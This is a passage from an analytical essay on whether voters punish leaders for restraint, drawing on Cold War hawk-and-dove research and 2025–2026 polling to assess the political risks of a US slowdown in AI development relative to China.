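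Nixon's visit to China in 1972 is the usual real-life example of hawks' advantage in making peace. Gallup found afterwards that 68 percent of Americans expected the visit to be at least fairly effective in improving world peace. It is unknown how they would have judged the same visit by a dove.

### Why voters believe a hawk

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons why the hawk lost less support. People were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they came to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

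The extra confidence makes sense if leaders know more than the public about whether a rival is trustworthy. Voters can't see the intelligence reports, but they can consider what a leader would have wanted to do anyway. Let *q* be the chance, in voters' minds, that conciliation is safe. Let *s* be the chance that this leader would propose it if it were safe, and *u* the chance that the leader would propose it if it were not. Once the leader has made the proposal, voters should think that

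chance it is safe = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*u*)

As a made-up example, suppose voters see a 50 percent chance that conciliation is safe. A dove would propose it every time it was safe and 80 percent of the time when it was not. A hawk would propose it half the time when it was safe and 5 percent of the time when it was not. A proposal from the dove would then raise voters' estimate only to 56 percent, while one from the hawk would raise it to 91 percent because it is out of character.

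The hawk in this example also misses half of the safe opportunities, while the dove takes all of them. Voters believe hawks who propose peace largely because hawks seldom do, so a country that elects only hawks may reach few agreements, though voters would trust them.

Brutger (2020), in *The Power of Compromise*, found a different reason why Republican presidents might have more freedom to compromise. In survey experiments on security and economic disputes, liberals supported compromise more than conservatives did. A Republican president who makes a deal can therefore probably count on some sympathy from the other party, whereas a Democrat faces opponents who are less supportive of compromise. This would help even a Republican without a reputation as a hawk. This advantage can't explain Mattes and Weeks's 23 points, because they varied party and reputation separately, but both advantages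 could exist at once.

Brutger also found that leaders can reduce or avoid the loss of approval by proposing the compromise themselves. This may not help a president who shows restraint without getting anything in return. People disapproved when President Richards took the initiative by withdrawing troops unilaterally.

### What a treaty costs a dove

Presidents who want an arms treaty must convince the Senate as well as the public, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that senators have the same difficulty believing a dove. They built a mathematical model in which each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could do with its resources. If the country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its rival devotes *n*, a politician values the outcome at

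*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*)

The term 1 − *m* is what remains for civilian use, and *m*/(*m* + *n*) is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for. The number *g* is how much the politician cares about that competition, so hawks have a higher *g*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the politician's preferred military share, *m* = √(*gn*) − *n*.

Suppose the rival spends 10 percent of its resources on arms and the country spends 15 percent. A dove with *g* = 0.4 would prefer to spend 10 percent, and a hawk with *g* = 0.9 would prefer 20. The dove would therefore want to cut spending even if the rival didn't. When a dovish president presents a treaty, most senators can't tell whether the rival is trustworthy or the president just wanted the cuts.

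The president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator whom others trust as an expert on defence. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the concession, because a well-informed hawk would demand far more to support a dangerous treaty, and other senators can see how much the president conceded.

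Kreps and colleagues compare four agreements with Moscow. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) and New START both limited long-range nuclear warheads after the Cold War.

| Agreement | President | Main concession to win support at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon | Weapons he mostly wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | Higher defence spending | None |
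| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START (2010) | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

The contrast between SORT and New START is more striking because the two treaties had similar terms. Bush's officials answered doubts about inspections mainly by pointing to an older treaty's arrangements and to good relations with Russia. Obama promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he sent New START to the Senate, and more after Republican gains in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had tried hardest to persuade, still withdrew his support, and Obama had to turn to another Republican, Bob Corker, for an endorsement. One opponent, Senator Jeff Sessions, argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. But Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, so senators had more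 reason to distrust Moscow than when they considered SORT.

Carter moved towards higher defence spending partly to win support for the SALT II arms control treaty. In August 1979 Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, and two colleagues asked him to increase defence spending by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter, who had requested 3 percent, resisted at first. He conceded part of the increase in October and went further in the five-year plan he announced that December.

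Kreps and colleagues think the treaty could have been ratified until the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, whereas General Rowny thought it had lost its chance months earlier. Nunn's behaviour gives some support to each view. He was reportedly leaning towards ratification, but on 17 December he joined 18 other senators in a letter complaining that America's military position was slipping.

These cases concern senators more than voters, whom Kreps and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model. Just before the New START vote, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent said they had heard little or nothing about it.

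Democratic presidents may also have faced the premium because of their party rather than because they were doves. In the model, a senator who distrusts the treaty can behave exactly like one who wants to deny the other party a victory. The historical comparison can't separate these explanations either, because it covers only two presidents from each party.

Adding weapons to get a treaty ratified may do little for a president's reputation with the public. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people notice the treaty more than the extra weapons, so a dove can oversee a military build-up and still look like a dove. That may be one reason so many Americans did not notice Carter's build-up.

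### How the rival reacts

In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, the president's approval depended partly on how China responded, and the researchers told participants what China had done. A real rival has to decide whether the president is sincere, and it might suspect a trick when a hawk suddenly becomes friendly, even if the change reassures Americans.

Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) cites evidence that foreign publics find doves more convincing. In survey experiments in 2021, Americans read that a Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic, and said whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power there and Russia closed one base, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk and about 46 percent if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and closed one of its nine bases, fewer than one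 in five wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made no clear difference. When Russia closed seven of the nine, 44 percent wanted to reciprocate.

If people in rival countries think as Americans do, American hawks have an advantage at home and a disadvantage abroad. But many of America's rivals don't hold competitive elections, so their leaders can pay less attention to public opinion. Goldfien argues that these leaders look for different things in a negotiating partner. A leader dealing with a democracy wants a partner who can persuade the voters, and so prefers a hawk. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. A leader dealing with an autocracy worries less about whether its ruler can persuade the public, and prefers a dove who truly wants an agreement.

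Goldfien's examples are Reagan with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin with Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Both pairs combined a hawk from a democracy with a dove from an autocracy, and both made peace. They are good cases for studying how such agreements come about, but they are not evidence of how often other combinations fail, because Goldfien chose two successes.

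On this theory, a dovish US president facing a hawkish dictator is in the worst position. The president would struggle to win support at home for an agreement that the dictator did not much want. The dictator might also be more likely to exploit American restraint, and in Mattes and Weeks's experiment the public punished a dove most heavily when that happened.

### Whether politicians act on the punishment they expect

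Politicians may avoid restraint because they expect voters to punish it, whether or not voters would. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo tested how much expectations matter in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020). They described an imaginary crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied the information about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it, and they thought that defying public opinion would be very damaging politically.

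This experiment fills an important gap left by surveys of ordinary people because it used real politicians. But the members were responding to public opinion, which could favour peace or force. The study therefore shows that expected punishment can influence decisions, but not that politicians always expect voters to favour the tougher choice. It also used a hypothetical crisis, in a country where wars are frequent and fought nearby.

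Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo also asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between parties or candidates whose characteristics varied at random. Security policy mattered about as much as economic policy, and citizens seemed to reward policies they agreed with, as the issue-voting model predicts. Friedman claims that leaders can benefit from a position most people reject. This is compatible with the finding only if looking strong gains leaders more support than the disagreement loses them, and his experiment did not compare the two effects.

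Some evidence suggests that American politicians act to avoid looking weak. Kennedy's advisers discussed defence as a way to improve his image, and Friedman quotes Dick Morris, who ran Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign, telling Clinton that he wanted to bomb Serbia "to look strong". Such remarks show what advisers believed about voters, but they are weaker evidence of why a president acted, since Clinton had other reasons for his policy in the Balkans.

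Goldfien cites research by James Kim suggesting that dovish presidents pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are far enough ahead in the polls to risk losing some support. If so, the historical record makes conciliation look safer than it is, because the presidents most likely to suffer for it tend to avoid it. But the same caution could also sustain an exaggerated fear of electoral punishment, because presidents who never test voters' tolerance for restraint can't discover that it is greater than they thought.

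### From invented presidents to real elections

People in these experiments know almost nothing about the leader beyond what the researchers tell them. In Friedman's experiment, belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's strength score by only 0.11 points, not much more than one hawkish position did. In his analysis of real elections, party mattered far more than defence. Americans have years of impressions of a real president, and most support a party, so one more policy is likely to change their opinion of that president much less than their opinion of a hypothetical one.

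Everyone in a survey experiment also learns what the president did. All respondents in the relevant half of Mattes and Weeks's sample read that Richards had withdrawn troops, but at most 17 percent of Americans had heard a lot about New START just before the Senate voted. If only that 17 percent had reacted, and as strongly as the sample did to a dove, disapproval of the president would have risen by about six points instead of 35. An opponent who repeated the charge of weakness throughout a campaign would reach many more people, but the president's supporters could also defend the policy, which nobody did in the experiment.

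A real president's reputation is also harder to determine than that of Richards, whom Mattes and Weeks could make a hawk in a sentence or two. In 2018 they suggested that Donald Trump's threats against North Korea might help him win Americans' support for talks with its leader, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that he had this advantage.

A fall in a leader's approval or perceived strength does not necessarily produce an equal fall in votes. In October 1980, Carter trailed Reagan badly on strong leadership, yet the two were almost level in voting intention in the ANES pre-election interviews.

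## American voters on AI and China, 2025 and 2026

None of these experiments dealt with AI. Most evidence on voters and AI comes from polls, and pollsters have asked about speed, safety and China in so many ways that either side of the argument can quote a large majority.

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

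The question about pace did not mention any drawback to slowing down. President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, and respondents who had just heard that argument might have answered differently.

### Speed against safety

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted on 12–15 December 2025. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI that would manage its possible risks to the country, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was similar in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which asked about the risk of mistakes and not about a rival. According to the Daily Beast, 77 percent in that poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent wanted to move fast. Naming China seems to have made little difference,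 although the two questions also differed in other ways.

The Fox question let people choose care and still expect America to stay ahead. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 and asked them to choose even if stricter rules might mean giving up the American lead in AI to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the stricter rules. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats.

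Support is at least as strong when the only stated drawback is slower development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent of respondents in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development if it meant fewer rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and 9 percent were opposed.

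These majorities are too large and consistent for one pollster's phrasing to explain them. But they favour rules that might slow AI as a side effect, and people who support safety standards may not want to delay AI deliberately.

A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 came closer to asking about deliberate delay. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. If anything, the timing should have increased support for a slowdown, because a researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called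 on the leading American companies to slow down together.

### The wish to stay ahead

Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more. Respondents gave almost identical answers when asked how worried they would be if China led.

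RAND concluded that the public shared the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest America must win. The survey answers do not fully support that conclusion, because respondents could rate leadership a 10 without giving up anything for it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology in a survey that covered several goals. A coalition of artists' organisations commissioned that survey, and it had an interest in the result because it wants protection from AI.

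Support for US leadership in AI looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. Asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI, 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54 percent to 34 percent), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

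Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. China was the choice of 36 percent and the United States of 12 percent, although the best American models were still ahead. Another 18 percent thought the two were level, and 33 percent were not sure. The pattern resembles 1960, when many Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles but few wanted to spend more on defence.

These beliefs make the Change Research result harder to interpret. Voters who think China already leads may see less to lose from stricter rules than voters who think the United States is ahead. If an opponent persuaded voters that America had a lead and was about to give it up, some might change their minds.

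### How wording produces both answers

In Gallup's survey, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must have given both answers (80 + 79 − 100). Change Research found the same combination in March 2025, when most of its 2,299 respondents wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

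People can give both answers consistently, because a question about importance lets them want both things, while a forced choice shows which they would give up first. Their choice depends on the sacrifice the pollster describes. "More slowly" is a small sacrifice, because a country can slow down and remain ahead, while "falling behind" is a larger one. The other option also affects the answer, since in Gallup's question anyone who wanted maximum speed had to accept weaker data security, which few people have any reason to want.

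Politicians can also choose which answers on a scale to combine. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent of Americans called leadership in AI extremely important, and 77 percent called it at least somewhat important. A politician who wants to race can say that 77 percent value leadership in AI, while one who wants to slow down can cite the 22 percent.

Older voters' apparent position on AI can depend heavily on the question asked. In the December Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more inclined than those under 30 to press ahead. But a Fox poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026 asked whether AI regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 88 percent of the oldest group chose the public interest, compared with 66 percent of the youngest.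 Older people may simply care more about both China and regulation.

Support for stopping AI development altogether varies even more with the answers a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. Politico's poll had people choose between a pause and continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits, as Landymore (2026) describes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Quinnipiac gave people four choices, including slowing down.

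| Poll | Alternative to stopping or pausing | Support for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Not supporting a pause | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing, for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Three others, including slowing down | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent chose to slow AI development. Many people who accept a pause when the alternative is carrying on would therefore probably prefer something milder. A CBS News poll that month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a 2024 survey of 1,040 voters reported by TIME, most preferred development with guardrails to either halting it or letting the industry develop AI without restrictions.

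Voters were less divided by party than the argument in Washington might suggest. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent told Politico they wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue. Among those who voted for the Democrat, Kamala Harris, the figures were 58 and 28 percent.

### What happens when someone raises China

Comparing polls can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the questions, dates and samples all differ. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tested this more directly in a survey published by 2024. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that let Americans develop AI as fast as possible, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

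Support for the fastest development rose from 19 to 33 percent, while support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. Limits remained the more popular choice, but their lead shrank from 47 points to 17, a large change for one argument to produce.

The method probably exaggerates the effect. Respondents heard an argument and then the same question again, so they could guess what the pollster was looking for, and they heard no counterargument. In a campaign, voters would hear both sides, but for months. Opinions may also have become harder to change since then, as AI has become more capable and familiar. That could explain why naming China in Fox's 2025 question had so little effect.

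A randomised experiment avoids the problem of asking the same person twice. The one direct test of the China argument seems to be a 2018 survey experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The researchers told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three read a short news article:

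- one quoted a senior National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- one quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- one gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should cooperate with China, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

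The article about staying ahead barely changed either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the Hawking article, which contained much the same warning, had no clear effect. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If these were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶), so the Musk result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

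The first article's weak effect is not good evidence that the China argument fails. The researchers had already told everyone in the experiment, including the group that read no article, that China was investing billions in an arms race, so the article could only add to the alarm this had raised. The survey is also eight years old, and few people then had used anything like today's AI.

Many respondents in the experiment did not treat racing and cooperating as opposites. On average, respondents agreed weakly with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Still, only 29 percent of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment.

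### Slowing alone or together

Mattes and Weeks found that a dovish president lost the most approval when China took advantage of American restraint. Voters may therefore judge an American AI slowdown partly by whether China slows as well. No experiment seems to have compared voters' reactions to a slowdown by the US alone with their reactions to one that China matches.

The nearest recent evidence is a question in the May 2026 Fox poll. Voters split 51 to 49 percent between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. But "other countries" could mean allies as easily as China, and acting independently could mean stricter rules or hardly any. The poll therefore can't show whether Republicans who preferred independence would object to a slowdown that also bound China.

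Voters may also doubt that China would keep its side of a bargain. In the older New Majority survey, 74 percent of respondents, and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. For people who feel this way, a matched slowdown amounts to a unilateral one unless inspectors can check compliance. The 2018 respondents were less pessimistic about cooperation in general. On average, they saw a 48 percent chance that the two countries could work together on making AI systems follow human values, and a 40 percent chance that they could do so on limiting surveillance by AI.

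### Which party voters trusted

In a *New York Times*/Siena poll released in mid-September 2026, 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two other polls that month give little support to the idea that voters preferred Trump's approach, though a hawk could read the lead that way because Trump was the one arguing for speed.

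| Poll, September 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 40% | 42% | — |
| Quinnipiac | 42% | 29% | 13%, volunteered |
| AP-NORC | 23% | 21% | 39% |

The Quinnipiac figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which counted "no difference" only if people volunteered it. AP-NORC offered distrust of both parties as an answer, and it was the most common choice. Many of the people who chose it probably name a party without much conviction when a pollster asks them to pick one.

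The first two polls differed by 15 points on AI, although their samples leaned about the same way on the economy, where Democrats led by seven points in one and six in the other. The most likely explanation is that few voters had a settled view of which party was better on AI, so small differences in the questions or the week's news had a large effect. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

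### The November elections

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political committees favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Its groups supported candidates of both parties, so the national swing alone can't explain its results. The results also don't prove that voters rejected candidates for being close to the industry, because that would require evidence that voters knew who was paying.

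Voters were much clearer about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, turned down a proposed review requirement for data centres and other projects. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

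The places that held votes were probably those where data centres were already controversial, and residents were worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. This may partly explain the remarkable 40 to 1 result. Some people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Someone can object to a nearby data centre for any of these reasons and still want America to have the best AI, with the data centres built elsewhere.

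Chow's report presents opposition to data centres as an influence on key races for Congress. A post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, suggests otherwise. Brent Buchanan, the firm's chief executive, said AI came last among the issues people said had driven their vote, at 1 percent. If that 1 percent had all switched from one party to the other, the national margin would have moved by only two points.

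AI may still have influenced voters who chose a different issue from the list. A voter angry about the electricity used by data centres, for example, might well have chosen the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted the new Congress to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Before the election, 71 percent had told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Voters can agree strongly with a policy without treating it as a priority, as they did with much of foreign policy during the Cold War.

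The September alarm about AI does not seem to have moved many votes. Quinnipiac polls showed Democrats leading the race for the House of Representatives by 49 to 38 percent on 10 September, as the warnings were beginning to spread, and by 51 to 39 percent on 29 September. Democrats could win without AI as an issue, since only 34 percent of voters approved of Trump's performance as president and the party led by 24 points on health care and 13 on the cost of living.

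### Why the midterms did not test a slowdown

The 2026 elections could not test whether voters punish a government for slowing AI, because Trump was pressing for faster development. A test would need a government that had slowed AI and an opponent who accused it of helping China by doing so. If the Republicans lost any votes over AI, it was for going too fast or regulating too little.

Democrats did not offer voters a clear alternative on speed. Rothschild describes them in September as agreeing that AI was urgent but lacking a common plan. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that one Democratic group spent $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans in swing districts. The advertisements attacked their 2025 votes for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, so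 opposing it was a very safe position. The group did not ask voters to accept slower progress or a Chinese lead.

The governors' races don't offer a clean comparison either. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, but neither had slowed the development of AI itself. Republicans could also hardly accuse the administration of letting China catch up through caution, because the administration was Republican.

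## What the record predicts for a president who slows AI

### Proposals so far

No US administration has yet carried out an AI slowdown. The most drastic proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. People who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

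In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, though President Trump could still veto the bill. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar in November called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

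On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These checks can take time, but the compact would not deliberately delay more capable systems.

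The United States came closest to slowing AI in June 2026. Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no power to block a launch. Later that month, the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them altogether. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safety limits on one of them (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). The White House then asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026).

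The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, little more than two weeks after they began (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). All these measures affected finished models, and companies could still develop better ones. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

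### The missile gap and the AI gap

Others besides Vagle have compared fear of Chinese AI with the missile gap. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), whose title alludes to a joke in *Dr. Strangelove*, lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among American anxieties about China, alongside gaps in hypersonic missiles and cobalt. *Do We Have an AI Gap* recalls that the government had spent the money by the time historians questioned the missile gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses the missile gap to warn against mistaken sprints for new military technology, but adds that some sprints are justified and that a country should keep gathering intelligence on its rivals.

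QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects to treating AI as a Cold War race because the United States and China are taking different paths and there is no single finish line. If that is right, neither country can be "behind" in the simple way that a country with fewer missiles is. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes a similar point about statistics on research, investment and adoption, which are so varied that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

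The charge is already circulating. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner said that Chinese developers had closed the gap and suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders (*The US-China AI war heats up* (2026)). A month later, two senior Republicans in Congress said that China was eroding the American lead, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)).

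In 1960 nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check such a claim, and even the agencies were wrong. Today anyone can test a model that its developer has released. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning users can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

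Public tests of AI models have not given Americans an accurate picture of which country leads. In Pew's June survey, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Better evidence would also do little to rebut a forecast. Kennedy said the Soviets "are going to be" ahead, and an opponent could say the same of China even if every current test favoured American models.

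Some of the evidence is also hidden. GPT-5.6 existed before the public could use it, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than three months. Military use is even harder to observe. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use fastest, and that a three-month lead can quickly disappear.

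A more important difference is that Eisenhower's restraint never put the United States behind. An AI slowdown could. Let *L* be China's lag in months, *s* the speed of American development during the slowdown and *c* the speed of Chinese development, both as a share of the normal American speed. China draws level after

*L* / (*c* − *s*) months

If China keeps developing at the normal American speed (*c* = 1), the results are as follows.

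| American speed | Months until China draws level, with a 3-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 3 | 7 |
| Half the normal speed | 6 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 28 |

The lead could last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, or if American companies had better models in reserve when the slowdown began. But most of these periods are well under a presidential term. A president who slowed AI unilaterally in the first year could easily face a true accusation at the next election that the United States had lost its lead, whereas Kennedy's 1960 accusation of a missile gap was false.

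### Popular caution would not stop a president looking weak

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to develop more carefully, even if that makes it slower. The Cold War record suggests that a president could follow their wishes and still lose standing. Voters supported the individual parts of Carter's foreign policy while thinking the country's position was getting worse. In Friedman's experiment, dovish positions made candidates look weaker, even though respondents agreed with dovish and hawkish positions about equally.

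If a president slows AI, we should expect majorities to keep supporting the policy while fewer people describe the president as strong, especially towards China. The drop would probably be small at first, since even in Friedman's experiment a single position changed a candidate's image only slightly, but it would grow if an opponent made the slowdown a main theme of the campaign.

The prediction would fail if the president's strength ratings held steady or rose after voters learned about the slowdown and heard the attack on it. That could happen if voters saw the president as standing up to powerful companies, an impression that the threat of 20 years in prison would support. But the heads of several of those companies asked for a slowdown themselves, which would make it harder to present the policy as defiance.

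### A visible Chinese advance would do more damage

Carter's ratings as a leader collapsed in 1980 while his policy towards Moscow was getting tougher. In the 1952 campaign, the lack of an end in sight in Korea hurt the Democrats more than the limits Truman had put on the war. Both cases suggest that voters react more to something going wrong than to restraint. If a Chinese model clearly beat every American one, or someone used Chinese AI in a serious attack, voters would have a result to judge even if they didn't understand the policy.

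Colaresi's finding also supports this prediction, since the leaders who suffered were the ones whose rivals did not return their cooperation. Mattes and Weeks's experiment fits it less well, because the dovish president lost approval before respondents heard how China had reacted. But many real voters would hardly notice a licensing rule for AI developers and would be much more likely to hear that China had overtaken America.

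Timing should matter too. A slowdown that began just after an inauguration would give China nearly four years to catch up before the next election, rather than the few months it would have if the slowdown began six months before the vote. If voters do mainly punish results, an early unilateral slowdown is riskier than a late one, even though presidents usually prefer to make unpopular decisions early.

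Daily polling would be a fairly good test of whether voters punish the restraint itself. They probably do if most of the fall in approval comes when the president announces the slowdown, and little more follows when China catches up. China catching up might also have a weaker effect than Sputnik did, because Sputnik surprised almost everyone, while many Americans already believe that China leads.

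### The economy would probably matter more than China

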